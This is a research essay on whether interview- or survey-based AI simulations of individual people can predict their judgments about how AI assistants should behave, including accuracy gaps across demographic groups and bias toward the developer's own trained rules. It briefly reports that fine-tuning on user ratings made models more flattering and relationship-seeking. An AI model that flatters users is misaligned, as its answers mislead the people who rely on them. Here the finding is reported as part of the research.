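- *The odds of each answer.* A replica could report that the person would choose "warn" six times in ten. Researchers can check this across many people, by testing whether answers with a predicted probability of 60% turn up about 60% of the time.
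- *The underlying values.* A replica could correctly state that the person cares about both safety and loyalty, without claiming to know which would win.
- *The view the person would reach after reflection.* Researchers can check this only by having people reflect, and the result may depend on whom they talk to and what they read.

A replica could probably infer from the interview that the person who lost a job for complaining about a faulty machine takes safety seriously. It might also correctly predict that the person would become more reluctant to report if the assistant's report went to the police instead of the safety officer. The HugAgent results suggest that it would have much more trouble predicting whether the person would switch from "report" to "warn".

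Suppose the person has also never thought about what an assistant should do with a user's secrets. When asked to choose between refusing, warning and reporting, they might pick "warn" because it seems the least drastic. When asked how bad it would be if the assistant kept quiet and the valve then failed, they might call that unforgivable. Even if a replica predicted both answers correctly, the developer would still have to decide which should guide the assistant.

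Before scoring replicas on an unfamiliar question, a developer could ask a few hundred real people the question twice, in two different formats, with "I have no view" among the options. If most of them gave the same answer both times, a replica would have a stable answer to predict. If half of them switched, a replica that gave one confident answer per person would be misleading, even if it matched every first answer.

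## For which people are simulations less accurate?

Replicas built in the same way can answer the same question more accurately for some people than for others. A developer could treat these differences as noise if they followed no pattern. But if replicas are less accurate for a whole group, such as older people or people who left school early, the developer gets a wrong picture of that group's views.

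People who call a simulation biased against a group may mean any of three failures:

- *Lower accuracy.* The simulation matches fewer answers from the group's members than from other people.
- *Flattening.* The simulated members agree with one another more than the real members do.
- *Misportrayal.* The simulated members answer as outsiders imagine they would.

A simulation can have one of these faults without the others. In an invented example, a researcher asks ten chemical plant workers from one town about the falsified safety record. Five want the AI assistant to report it because they work near the valve, but outsiders imagine that plant workers hate informers.

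| | Report | Warn | Refuse | Answers matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The ten workers | 5 | 3 | 2 | – |
| Flattened simulation | 10 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Misportrayed simulation | 1 | 3 | 6 | 2.6 on average |
| Right shares, wrong people | 5 | 3 | 2 | 3.8 on average |

(The averages assume that simulated answers are assigned to workers at random.) The flattened simulation matches the most answers, although it leaves out the opinions of half the group. The simulation with exactly the right share of each opinion matches fewer. So researchers who compare groups only by accuracy could miss flattening, or even prefer the flattened simulation.

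### How a good average hides a minority

Suppose the town has 100 adults, including the ten plant workers. A set of replicas matches 72% of the other residents' answers but only 42% of the workers', which is not much better than guessing among three options. Overall accuracy is 0.9 × 72 + 0.1 × 42, or 69%, about what Park and colleagues' interview replicas scored on the General Social Survey. A 30-point shortfall for one resident in ten therefore lowers overall accuracy by only three points, and nobody could detect it from the overall figure.

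The problem is just as hard to see in the town's totals. If half the workers favour reporting but the simulation showed none of them in favour, its estimate of support across the whole town would be off by only five points, which is about the margin of error in a real poll of 400 people.

### Two early warnings

In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), Santurkar, Durmus and four colleagues compared several language models' answers to Pew opinion poll questions with those of 60 groups of Americans. The models' answers differed from the groups' about as much as Democrats and Republicans differ on climate change. The mismatch persisted when the researchers told the models to answer as members of a particular group. The groups whose opinions the models reflected worst included people aged 65 and over and widowed people. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues later pointed out that such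 rankings partly depend on how evenly each group's answers are split, so they may exaggerate how little the models had learned about widowed people.

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2025) argued that models used in place of human participants misportray groups and flatten the differences within them because of how developers train the models. People seldom mention their race or sex when they write, so much of the text that does mention a group is written by people outside it. A model simulating a blind woman may therefore draw on what sighted people have written about blind women. Training also rewards a model for producing likely text, so views that are less common within a group tend to disappear from its answers.

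They tested this on four models, in a series of studies with 3,200 people from 16 demographic groups, and found both problems. Changing the prompts and settings reduced the problems but did not remove them.

The argument about misportrayal seems stronger to me than the one about flattening, and the difference matters for what developers could fix.

If a third of a group holds a view, a model that had learned its training text perfectly would express that view about a third of the time when simulating the group. Flattening may therefore come less from the training text than from later training, in which developers reward the answers that raters prefer, and from prompts that ask for a single best answer. Developers could change either of those more easily than they could change the mix of people who write online.

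### Worse than ignoring the group

Demographic personas still have these problems with current models. *When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, 2026) compared answers from three leading models with responses to ten high-quality surveys from the United States and Canada. The models answered as members of groups defined by sex, age, education, race or ethnicity, income and employment. The questions covered health, employment, crime, politics, technology use, education and values.

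The models' answers for a group were less accurate than the survey's overall average. In other words, someone who wanted to know how unemployed people had answered would have done better to assume that they answered like everyone else. This can happen even if a model knows which way a group leans. Suppose 50% of all respondents would let an AI system read their medical records, including 54% of graduates and 47% of other people. A model that gives 70% for graduates and 35% for the rest has the direction right but is wrong by 16 and 12 points. The overall average is wrong by only four and three. (A researcher has that average only after surveying real people, so this is a harder test than it may seem.)

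The simulations were less accurate for people with less education, lower incomes or no job, and for racial and ethnic minorities. They shrank the differences between groups on some topics, exaggerated them on others, and rarely showed correctly which groups differed most. They also erased real differences in what groups reported about access to services and other parts of daily life.

That last error could matter for questions about how AI models should behave. For example, many people's views on whether an AI assistant should call an ambulance or the police without asking probably depend on what happened the last time someone called. A simulation that leaves out such differences would make people seem to agree on the rule more than they do.

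Ratto also found that different models sometimes misrepresented the same group in different ways on the same question. A developer who corrects for a group's error in one model therefore can't assume the same correction will work in another.

### Errors that cancel

Pollsters have found large errors for groups too. In tests that Pew published on 30 September 2026, Smith and colleagues built "digital twins" from profiles containing a set list of variables. The results were especially inaccurate for Republicans and Black adults.

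The exaggerated group differences and nearly universal answers that Smith reports can both occur when a model gives each person the most likely answer for their group. Suppose 60% of one group and 40% of another support a rule. The model would predict 100% support in the first group and 0% in the second, increasing the difference from 20 percentage points to 100. If the groups are the same size, predicted overall support would still be correct at 50%.

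The Verasight test with invented respondents is a less extreme example. Morris and colleagues report an average error of 6.6 points for the whole sample, but 13.8 for Democrats, 11.7 for Republicans and 10.4 for independents. The error can be larger for every party than for the whole sample because errors in opposite directions partly cancel when the parties are combined. Suppose a town is half Democrat and half Republican, and 60% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans support a rule. A simulation that gives 74% and 28% is 14 points too high for Democrats and 12 too low for Republicans, but its total of 51% is only one point above the real 50%.

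Adding simulated respondents barely reduces this kind of error. When Morris and colleagues increased their number from 500 to 5,000, the average error fell only from 6.8 to 6.7 points. In a real poll, ten times as many respondents would cut the random error by about two thirds.

Errors can also cancel in tests for political bias. Park and colleagues checked whether simulated answers leaned to one side on 92 survey questions that tend to divide liberals and conservatives. The combined replicas' answers were 0.01 standard deviations too conservative, a negligible amount. But the same replicas tied people's attitudes too closely to their ideology. The average can show no lean if simulated liberals are too liberal and simulated conservatives are too conservative.

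Nobody has established why Pew's errors were larger for Republicans and Black adults. For Black adults, the models may have relied too much on party. Most Black Americans vote Democratic, but many hold more conservative views on religion or social questions than white Democrats do. A model that gives them a typical Democrat's opinions would get those views wrong. A Black Republican would be even harder to simulate, because neither group's stereotype fits.

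Results for small groups need some caution because pollsters know less about what the real members think. An earlier Verasight test, quoted in FlowingData's *Real polling asks real people unlike synthetic sampling* (2025), found an average error of about eight points for the main demographic groups. The error reached 15 points for Black respondents on disapproval of President Trump, and as high as 30 points for a smaller group. If a poll includes 180 people from a group, chance typically moves their result by about four points, so it is unlikely to explain a 15-point error. If the poll includes only ten, chance typically moves the result by about 16 points, so a 30-point error is weak evidence about the simulation's accuracy.

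### Do interviews narrow the gaps?

Personas are based on little except a person's group, so they might represent some groups poorly. A replica also uses information about the individual, which should help most with people who are unlike the stereotype of their group. In 2024, Park and colleagues reported that accuracy differed less between racial and ideological groups when simulations used interviews instead of demographic descriptions. Their current results support this much less clearly.

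They measure the gap in accuracy between the group that a simulation predicts best and the one it predicts worst. On the General Social Survey, the gaps in percentage points were:

| Participants grouped by | Demographic persona | Combined replica | Retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political ideology | 7.9 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Education | 6.9 | 2.7 | 3.5 |
| Income | 3.7 | 2.6 | 3.9 |

The combined replicas had smaller gaps than the personas in all three rows. However, the interviews seem to have contributed little to the improvement on ideology. The interview replicas' gap of 6.9 points was not significantly smaller than the personas' 7.9, but the survey replicas' gap of 4.5 was. Perhaps a questionnaire is better at revealing where people disagree with their own side. A conservative who supports gun permits will say so if asked about them in a survey, but may never mention it when telling their life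 story.

Using interviews widened the accuracy gap between racial groups from about 1.8 points for demographic personas to 3.6 for interview replicas, a statistically significant increase. For the other types of simulation, the gap did not differ significantly from that of the personas.

Interviews still made the replicas more accurate for every racial group, though some groups gained more than others. Overall accuracy rose from 60.4% with personas to 69.4% with interviews. If the gap between racial groups was 1.8 points with personas, no group scored above 62.2% with them, and if the gap was 3.6 points with interviews, no group scored below 65.8%. Every group therefore gained at least three or four points.

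The unequal gains have several possible explanations. The software that transcribed the interviews may have made more mistakes with some accents, or some participants may have been less willing to talk about race and the police to an AI interviewer. The model may also be better at drawing conclusions from some life stories than from others. Park and colleagues' results don't distinguish between these explanations.

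The size of a gap also doesn't show which group the simulations were least accurate for. A gap of 3.6 points by race could mean they did worst for Black, Asian or white participants. The gap also tends to be above zero even when a simulation is equally accurate for every group, because some groups will score higher by chance. These chance gaps tend to be larger when groups are small, and the study had 833 participants who identified as white, 154 as Black and 53 as Asian (they could choose more than one). On personality and the economic games, most gaps were no larger than those the researchers got by shuffling the group labels at random.

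The differences by gender were at most 0.8 points and were not significant for any type of simulation. The combined replicas had a larger gap than the personas only for religious attendance, at 3.9 points compared with 2.7.

### When the people are less consistent

The retest column shows that some groups repeat their own answers less often than others. If one group repeats 82% of its answers and another repeats 77%, we would expect replicas to be less accurate for the second group even if the model represented both groups' views equally well. The combined replicas' accuracy gap was the same size as the gap in people's own consistency for ideology, and slightly smaller for education and income.

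This is good evidence that the combined replicas add little unfairness of their own between these groups, but it isn't proof, because the two 5.2-point gaps could involve different groups. For example, the replicas might be least accurate for moderates, while conservatives change their answers most.

A flawed survey can also make some groups' answers less consistent than others'. People with less schooling may change their answers because the questions use long sentences and unfamiliar words, not because their opinions are weaker. In that case, the comparison with the retest explains why the replicas are less accurate for these people, but a developer who uses the replicas still gets worse information about what this group thinks.

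### Richer, more educated and more moderate people

Peng and colleagues found clearer differences with their survey replicas. The replicas tended to be more accurate for people with more education or higher incomes, and for people with moderate political views or moderate religious attendance. To find these patterns, they trained a statistical model to predict the accuracy of each participant's replica across all the new studies from 14 demographic questions. They then examined how the prediction changed when they varied one trait and kept the others fixed.

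The higher accuracy for political moderates may come from the partial credit for near misses. A replica that always answers 4 on a scale from 1 to 7 scores 100% for someone who also answers 4, but only 50% for someone who answers 1 or 7. If moderates tend to choose the middle of the scale, their replicas will look more accurate even if the model has no special information about them.

The results for education and income are harder to explain this way. They match Ratto's findings for personas, even though Peng and colleagues' replicas used more than 500 answers from each person. Park and colleagues' combined replicas had smaller gaps by education than their personas did, but the test questions in that study were also closer to the information in the prompt. One explanation that fits all three studies is that a model without relevant information defaults to a general picture of people, which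 resembles educated and well-off people more than others. Nobody has tested this directly.

If this explanation is right, the gaps in accuracy should be widest on unfamiliar questions, where developers most want to use replicas. A replica of a retired cleaner might do well on questions about religion and family, which her interview covered, but answer more like a graduate when asked whether an AI assistant should report its user.

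None of these comparisons shows whether replicas make answers within a group too similar. Park and colleagues' figures for variance compression describe the whole sample. The overall spread of answers can look almost right even when one group's answers are far too uniform, just as overall accuracy can hide poor accuracy for a minority.

### People missing from the data

Researchers can measure a gap in accuracy only for people who took part. Park and colleagues set recruitment targets to match the American population, but only 2.3% of participants had no high school degree, against a target of 10.6% (about 24 people instead of 112). The sample also had too few people from the South (30.2% against 38.0%) and too many Democrats (35.3% against 27.0%).

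Researchers often correct for underrepresentation by giving more weight to the people they have too few of. Here, each of the 24 people who left school early would count nearly five times. That would fix their share of the total, but it wouldn't add any information about the people who stayed away. Early school leavers who are willing to talk to a computer for two hours and then fill in questionnaires may differ from those who aren't. Participants who dropped out before the second round were also harder to predict, which suggests that replicas of people who never joined would be less accurate too.

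The study took place entirely in English, and Park and colleagues say it is an open question whether the method works as well in other languages and cultures. Someone who speaks Spanish at home could do the interview in English, but would probably tell a shorter, simpler story. If the interview were in Spanish and the survey in English, the replica would have to translate as well as predict.

Most tests outside the United States have been in rich countries. The German, Dutch and wider European tests all used simulations built from survey answers, so they provide no evidence about the accuracy of simulations built from interviews in other languages.

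Simulations may be less accurate for people outside the United States. *Which Humans?* (2023), by Atari, Xue and colleagues, compared the answers of OpenAI's GPT models with those of people in many countries. The further a country was from the United States culturally, the less its people's answers resembled the models'. Those models are old, and they were given no information about individual people. But a replica relies on its base model when it lacks information about a person, so it would probably be less accurate in those cases for a farmer in Ethiopia than for a teacher in Ohio.

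This is a practical problem for AI developers, whose products are used worldwide. A panel of 1,000 American replicas could be very accurate about Americans and still be a poor guide to how an assistant should handle a worker's secrets in a country where reporting an employer is dangerous.

A developer who wants to know whether replicas work for a particular group has to recruit enough of its members to check. If the group makes up 10% of the population, a random sample of 200 people will include about 20 of them. On any one question, the replicas' accuracy for those 20 would have a margin of error of about 22 percentage points. With 200 members, the margin would be about seven points. A random sample would need about 2,000 people to include 200 members, so recruiting from the group directly is much cheaper.

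## Can replicas predict people's judgments about how AI should behave?

Nobody appears to have published a test of whether interview replicas answer questions about how AI should behave the same way as the people they copy. One study comes close, but it uses replicas built from short self-descriptions. Others cover related subjects, such as moral dilemmas and attitudes to technology.

### What developers have asked the public

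In OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries each read 5 to 20 prompts on contested subjects and ranked four possible responses to every prompt. A reasoning model then ranked the same responses according to the Model Spec. People agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI changed the Spec in response to some of these disagreements.

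All the participants were real people, but OpenAI used models for other parts of the work. A model wrote most of the candidate responses by imitating different points of view. In one version of the process, a model also studied the disagreements and proposed changes to the Spec. This was faster than using a researcher, but it missed things. In one conversation, the automated process failed to infer, as a researcher had, that participants would want the model to recognise an indirect sign of suicidal intent.

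OpenAI did not ask the participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant. Replicas could cheaply answer this question in their place, if they were accurate.

Other projects have relied on real people. In 2023 Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI project trained a model on principles chosen by members of the public. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) points out that principles with majority support would govern the model even for people who rejected them. Meta's Community Alignment dataset covers 15,000 participants from five countries, according to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026). PRISM, an academic dataset from 2023, records what 1,500 people said they wanted from AI and how they rated the responses of 21 models.

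Some researchers already use simulated PRISM participants. In *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025), GPT-4o role-played them and produced about 110,000 preferences between responses. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* warns that synthetic feedback shifts decisions from the people who contribute data to a model and whoever writes its prompt.

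### The closest direct test

*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well such role-play matches the real people. Two years after PRISM, 530 of its participants, from 52 countries, accepted an invitation to return. Each person talked to four models at once without knowing which was which, then ranked them. The conversations were about a topic of the person's choice, their values, a controversial subject, or their emotional wellbeing.

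The researchers then had GPT-4o play each participant. Its prompt contained the person's demographics, a description of their values, and a few sentences they had written in 2023 about how AI should behave. In one version, the replica ranked the models after reading the person's four conversations, and in the other it ranked them after holding its own conversations.

| Source of the ranking | Favourite model matched | Pairs of models in the right order |
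|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 25% | 50% |
| Replica, after its own conversations | 32.3% | 56% |
| Replica, after reading the person's conversations | 40.1% | 61% |
| The person's own ratings | 68.8% | 79% |

The last column converts the study's rank correlations into percentages. The table leaves out a useful baseline, which is naming the most popular model every time. This would match about 33% of favourites, based on the odds that Kirk and colleagues report. The replicas that held their own conversations did no better than that, and those that read the real conversations closed only about a fifth of the gap between this baseline and people's own consistency.

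That consistency figure compares a person's ratings of the four models with their ranking of them in the same sitting. A retest two weeks later, as in Park and colleagues' study, would probably give a lower figure, so the replicas' shortfall may look larger here than it would by that measure.

The replicas did much better as a group. Their overall scores for the four models correlated 0.98 or 0.99 with people's, though that is a correlation across only four data points. The replicas also ranked the models in the same order as people did, except that one version swapped the top two.

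Part of the explanation is that the replicas favoured whichever model came first in the prompt. Those that held their own conversations ranked the first model best 44.9% of the time and the last one 7.2%. People ranked the model in each position best between 23% and 29% of the time. The researchers had shuffled the order, so this bias cancelled out across the group but made many individual rankings less accurate. Future studies could reduce the problem by asking each replica several times with the models in different orders.

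The replicas' choice of topics may be harder to fix. When they chose their own subjects, they mostly raised general debates such as remote work and universal basic income. Only real people brought up abortion, immigration to Britain, or Israel and Palestine. A developer who asked replicas to suggest difficult cases might miss the ones that divide people most.

GPT-4o is an old model, and Kirk and colleagues say they tested a common but simple method, not the best one available. Ranking chatbots is also different from judging what a chatbot should do. Someone may enjoy talking to an assistant that flatters them and still think assistants shouldn't flatter people.

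### How much do personal details help?

A replica needs to predict people's choices better than a method that ignores who is choosing. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) indicates how well such a method can do. Participants in OpenAI's exercise had also rated and written criteria for a good response. One prompt came from a manager who thought women were too emotional to lead and wanted to avoid hiring them without being sued. Some participants wanted the model to state a clear moral objection, while others wanted a neutral tone that didn't scold.

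The researchers combined these criteria into a score for each response. They had 685 of the original participants and 297 new people rank new responses to 140 of the prompts. When two responses had different scores, people preferred the one with the higher score a little over 60% of the time. The score is the same for every reader, so it uses no information about the individual. The replicas in PRISM-X, which used information about each person, ordered 61% of pairs correctly. The similarity may be a coincidence because the two studies compared different things, but it is a reason to include a baseline without individual information in any future test.

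Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, examined the question more directly. Using 29,347 ratings from PRISM, they tried to predict which responses people would choose, with and without information about the person. The best use of personal information improved accuracy by 0.13 percentage points, compared with 1.11 points from a better model of what people in general like.

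One reason is that people state such similar priorities. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants rated the importance of helpful responses at 90 on average and factual ones at 89, which does little to distinguish one person from another. Stated priorities also revealed little about the concrete features that people rewarded, such as length. In PRISM-X, 92% of returning participants agreed that what they had written two years earlier still reflected their preferences. But even a stable statement gives a replica little information about the person if everyone would agree with it.

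Specific complaints were more useful. People who had asked for shorter answers in one conversation gave length less weight when they rated responses in others. So an interviewer who wants to predict judgments about AI should probably show people some responses and ask what is wrong with them, instead of asking them to describe an ideal assistant. However, most participants had only about six conversations, which were too few for Chen and colleagues to estimate individual preferences well. With more data on each person, personal information might help more.

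### Simulated panels without the people

*Social Choice Foundations for Simulation-Augmented Generation* describes a more ambitious use, in which an AI system would answer contested questions by consulting simulations of real individuals and combining their views. A user might ask, for example, whether a country should have compulsory military service. Consulting a thousand simulations for every question would be slow, so the researchers developed a method for choosing about ten.

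They prove that the system can choose responses fairly in the following sense. Suppose it selects ten responses and leaves out one that 30% of people like. Some member of that 30% likes the omitted response least. At least three of the ten selected responses must each be liked at least that much by someone in the group. The system needs simulations of only a small random sample of people to choose for a whole country.

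The proof covers the selection step, so how well the result represents real people still depends on how closely each simulation matches its person. The researchers tested the method on political questions from Remesh, a platform for collecting public opinion, and on personal disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. They had no data on how the real people would have rated the responses, so they could check only whether the ten chosen simulations represented the other simulations. If every simulated plant worker opposed reporting a false safety record when the real workers would have supported it, the chosen simulations would oppose it too.

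The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a non-profit that runs public consultations on AI, is developing a test that compares models' predictions with people's real answers. *The Digital Twin Evaluation Framework* uses CIP's Global Dialogues, which survey about 1,000 people from 50 to 70 countries in each round. A model receives a group's demographic profile and its answers to some questions, then predicts how the group's answers to another question will be distributed. For example, it might receive young urban American women's views on emotional bonds with pets and fictional characters, then predict how acceptable they find emotional bonds with chatbots.

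This is a model-behaviour test, or close to one, but it concerns groups instead of individuals, and CIP has described the method without giving scores. The survey data also limits how small the groups can be. *The Global Representativeness Index* (2026) finds that the Global Dialogues represent men and women almost perfectly and continents fairly well, but when it divides people by country, sex and age together, about two thirds of the sample's weight is in the wrong groups. A model that disagrees with the survey about a group as small as older women in Indonesia could therefore be closer to the truth than the survey is.

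### Asking people to judge their own personas

Researchers can show people a simulation of themselves and ask how good it is, instead of comparing answers. *AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026) did this with 20 people who had chatted with an AI companion for a month, exchanging an average of about 160 messages each. A model used the chats to infer each person's values, answer questions as that person, and explain its reasoning. The participants then examined the results in a two-hour interview.

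By the end, 13 of the 20 participants were convinced that AI can understand human values, but the model's predictions on a 57-question values survey agreed only moderately with their own answers. It tended to overestimate how much people valued independence and underestimate how much they valued tradition. Participants also complained that it gave too much weight to things they had mentioned in passing, missed cultural nuances, and relied on stereotypes.

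People were most willing to accept an answer when it matched both their position and how strongly they held it. In a case like the false safety record, "the assistant should probably warn the worker" and "anything else would be unforgivable" both count as choosing "warn", even though the second is a much stronger view.

A person's approval of their replica is weak evidence that it is accurate. Someone who has never thought about whether an AI assistant should report its user could read a fluent answer in their own style and adopt it as their opinion. Yun and colleagues treat the 13 converts as a warning, because a system that seems to understand people could also manipulate them. Researchers should collect people's own answers before showing them anything from the replica.

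### Moral dilemmas

Early results on moral judgment were encouraging. *Can AI language models replace human participants?* (Dillion et al., 2023) reported a correlation of 0.95 between GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios and people's average ratings. But this correlation was across scenarios, so a model could score well just by rating murder as worse than rudeness.

Models matched people less well on harder cases. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) compared models' and people's choices about which of two patients should receive a kidney. When one patient was better placed in every respect, more than 90% of people usually agreed, and the models agreed with them. When the considerations conflicted, most models often chose the patient most people had rejected. These models gave more weight than people did to the years of life a transplant would add, and less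 to how long a patient had waited.

The models also chose the less popular answer far less often than people did. In one set of 14 dilemmas, people chose the less popular patient 17.3% of the time, while eight models, asked 60 times each, did so between 0.2% and 6.2% of the time. People often chose to toss a coin when the researchers offered that option, but the models rarely did. Rewording the option, for example as "I need more information", hardly changed this.

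Most of these tests asked the models for their own choices, so they are evidence about base models, and fairly old ones. But the researchers also tested a simple kind of survey replica by giving models examples of a particular person's decisions and asking them to predict that person's other decisions. The models failed to recover individual preferences, which is discouraging because each new dilemma was very similar to the examples.

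A developer who asked a panel like this about the false safety record would probably learn which answer is most popular, unless the case is as contested as the kidney dilemmas. The developer would be much less likely to learn that a fifth of people disagree or that many can't decide.

### A lean towards technology

Questions about how AI should behave are also questions about technology, and Peng and colleagues found that their survey replicas consistently favoured technology. The replicas were more accepting of algorithms in hiring than the people they copied, and described targeted online advertising as less intrusive. They generally treated technology as a safe tool under human control. They also rated ideas as less creative because the ideas came from humans.

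The replicas also gave more trusting answers about other people and more support for regulating fees and for paying taxes to improve healthcare, so their answers did not simply favour business. Still, a developer who asked them whether an AI system should screen job applicants would probably get too favourable an answer.

The same study found that the replicas' correlation across people was higher than usual for questions about technology. This may seem to contradict the lean, but a correlation doesn't change if every answer moves up by the same amount. In an invented example, five people rate how acceptable it is for an AI system to screen job applications, from 1 to 7:

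| | Person | Replica |
|---|---|---|
| Asha | 1 | 3 |
| Boris | 2 | 4 |
| Carmen | 3 | 5 |
| Dmitri | 4 | 6 |
| Ellen | 5 | 7 |

The correlation is perfect, but each replica rates the system two points higher than the person it simulates. If a rating of 5 or more counts as acceptance, one person in five accepts the system, compared with three replicas in five.

Real replicas are much less accurate than this at ranking people. If the lean were equally large for everyone, researchers could estimate it by asking a sample of real people and then subtract it. Peng and colleagues don't establish where the lean comes from, but they mention as possible sources the text models learn from, later training on human feedback, and the instructions a company adds to its model.

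### The circularity argument

The second possible cause raises a serious objection to using replicas for this purpose. A replica that has too little information about its person falls back on its base model's default answers. On most subjects, the default is just a guess about what people think, but on a question about how AI should behave, it may also be a rule that the developer trained the model to follow. A developer who asks replicas what the public thinks of a rule could therefore mistake the model's training for public opinion.

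Suppose 55% of people think an AI assistant should never report a user without asking first, and the developer has trained its model to follow that rule. Suppose also that 40% of replicas, chosen at random, repeat the model's default, while the others answer correctly. Support for the rule among the replicas will be 0.6 × 55 + 40, or 73%. If the developer then retrains the model to follow the opposite rule, most replicas will appear to favour that rule instead, even though public opinion hasn't changed. Support for the original rule will fall to 0.6 × 55, or 33%, leaving 67% for the new one.

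Adding more replicas would not help, because they would all share the same default. Replicas could also score well on the General Social Survey and still have this problem, because developers don't train their models to hold a view on most of its questions.

In OpenAI's own exercise, the model that ranked responses by the Spec had earlier been trained on data about human preferences, and OpenAI says this probably influenced how it read the Spec. If so, some of the 80% agreement may come from what the model had already learned about people's preferences rather than from the written rules matching what people want.

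Peng and colleagues' survey replicas and Park and colleagues' economic games provide some evidence that replicas' answers shift toward the model's default, though on the General Social Survey the combined replicas were closer to the people. Zhang and Ma suggest that training on human feedback may reward coherent and respectable answers, and so suppress the intuitive ones that people give. Nobody seems to have tested whether changing a model's rules changes what its replicas report as people's opinions of those rules.

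### Three ways around it

A replica given more information about someone should rely less on its default answers. Park and colleagues' combined replicas had half the mean bias of demographic personas. But life stories may contain little that is relevant to AI. In HugAgent, an interview about a different policy barely improved predictions of people's current beliefs.

More detail can also make a lean worse. DAPLab, a research group at Columbia University that includes several of Peng's colleagues, reports that richer persona descriptions led to more progressive answers. In one of the group's papers on this, a language model wrote the personas, so the added detail may have reflected the model's own lean. A transcript of what a real person said should carry less of this risk, as long as a model doesn't summarise it first.

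A developer could run its replicas on a competitor's model, which would not have been trained on the developer's own rules. However, it would have been trained on the competitor's rules, which may be similar. Peng and colleagues tried several other models, but none improved on their best results. A model trained only to continue text would not have been trained to follow any developer's rules, but in Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues' census study, such models spread their answers nearly evenly across the options for every question. Comparing replicas of the same people on several base models is still useful because if their answers differ, at least one set is wrong, though replicas that agree could still share a mistake.

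Training a model further on people's actual decisions, known as fine-tuning, can correct its default judgments. Dickerson and colleagues fine-tuned models on 3,960 decisions by 132 people about which patients should get a kidney. The best model's accuracy on the same people's other decisions rose from 58% to 77%, and its treatment of patients' drinking habits moved closer to the participants'. But a decision tree, a simple statistical method that doesn't use a language model, reached 78% after training on the same decisions.

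The fine-tuned models also learned to give undecided answers more often, but more than 60% of their undecided answers were for choices where the person had a preference. They also missed more than 75% of the cases where the person was undecided.

The human data also has to record the right kind of judgment. In PRISM-X, fine-tuning on people's ratings of responses made models more flattering and more eager to form a relationship with the user, because people had rewarded those traits. A replica trained on such ratings might predict which response someone would pick in the moment, but not how they think AI should behave.

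### A study that could settle it

A decisive study would need new interviews, for which Park and colleagues' method is a good model. Researchers could recruit a representative sample of 1,000 American adults, plus 200 people from each of five groups for which simulations have done badly or have barely been tested. These might be people who left school early, Black Americans, Spanish speakers, workers in the jobs that the cases describe, and young adults in a country such as Kenya. *The Ghost Annotator* (2026) gives some reason to include the last group. It found that in several tests of content moderation, models' judgments were furthest from those of young men from sub-Saharan Africa. Paying each participant $60 would cost $120,000 for the first round.

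Every participant would tell their life story in the language they prefer. A random half would also spend twenty minutes criticising AI responses on subjects that the later questions don't cover. Comparing how accurately the replicas predict each half's answers would show whether the life story alone is enough.

Two weeks after the interview, each person would answer 30 model-behaviour questions from a pool of 60. The subjects could come from existing surveys, such as the European one used in *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (2026), which covers AI in recruitment, monitoring and automatic dismissal. But the cases should be new, and stay unpublished until the replicas have answered, so that the results can't leak into a model's training data. The people who write the interview script shouldn't see the cases. Participants would get the options in random order, including "I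 have no view", and would answer the same questions again two weeks later.

The choice of cases could also test the circularity argument. In a third of the cases, two developers' published rules would require opposite answers. In the rest, the rules would agree or not cover the case. The researchers would build every replica twice, once on each developer's model. If the argument is right, each set of replicas should err towards the rules of the company that made its model. A laboratory experiment could test this more cleanly. Researchers would train two copies of an open model to follow opposite rules, build the same replicas on both, and check whether the same people appear to hold different opinions.

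The interview replicas would compete against the most common answer, the base model alone, demographic personas, survey replicas, and a statistical method trained on 200 other participants' answers to the same question. The researchers would have to publish a pass mark before collecting any data. A reasonable one might be:

1. The replicas cover at least half the distance from the most common answer to the retest, as they did on the General Social Survey, and beat the statistical method.
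2. They cover at least 40% of that distance in each of the five additional groups.
3. The share of replicas choosing each option is within five percentage points of the real share in nine cases out of ten.
4. Where a developer's rules give an answer, replicas built on its model overstate people's support for that answer by no more than three points on average.

Other researchers might choose different numbers. With 30 answers from each of 200 people, the study would measure a group's average accuracy on these cases to within about two points, so it could detect a serious failure in any of the five groups. If the most common answer matched 50% of people's choices and the retest matched 76%, the replicas would need 63% accuracy overall to meet the first condition's halfway mark. In a group with the same two figures, they would need 60.4% to meet the second condition.

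## How can replica answers be combined with real ones?

Replicas that failed a test like this could still be useful alongside real answers. A developer with a panel of 1,052 interviewed people could put a new question to 100 of them, have replicas of all 1,052 answer it, and use the 100 real answers to correct the replicas' answers. Statisticians call this correction *prediction-powered inference* (PPI). *The Mixed Subjects Design* (Broska, Howes and van Loon, 2025) applies it to studies that use language models. In a mixed subjects design, researchers treat the real answers as the standard and the simulated answers as extra evidence, and they measure how much that evidence adds.

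Skipping the correction is risky even when replicas have scored well on a test. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) explain in *This human study did not involve human subjects* that even rare errors can distort a result if they occur more often among some people than others. They cite a computer simulation in which 90% of the predicted answers were right, yet the 95% confidence intervals from a regression using those predictions contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

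### How the correction works

Suppose the developer asks whether an AI assistant should report the false safety record, and gets these invented results:

| | Share choosing "report" |
|---|---|
| The 100 people asked | 50% |
| Replicas of those 100 people | 58% |
| Replicas of the other 952 people | 62% |

The figure from the replicas of the people asked is eight points too high. If the figure from the other replicas is too high by the same amount, the true figure for the other 952 people is about 54%.

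The general formula for an average is:

> θ = (1/n) Σ Yᵢ + λ × [(1/N) Σ f(Zⱼ) − (1/n) Σ f(Xᵢ)]

- *θ* is the estimate of the average answer in the population.
- *n* is the number of people asked, and *Yᵢ* is the answer person *i* gave.
- *N* is the number of people simulated but not asked.
- *Xᵢ* is the information in the prompt about person *i*, who was asked, and *Zⱼ* is the same for person *j*, who was not.
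- *f* is the replica's answer, given that information.
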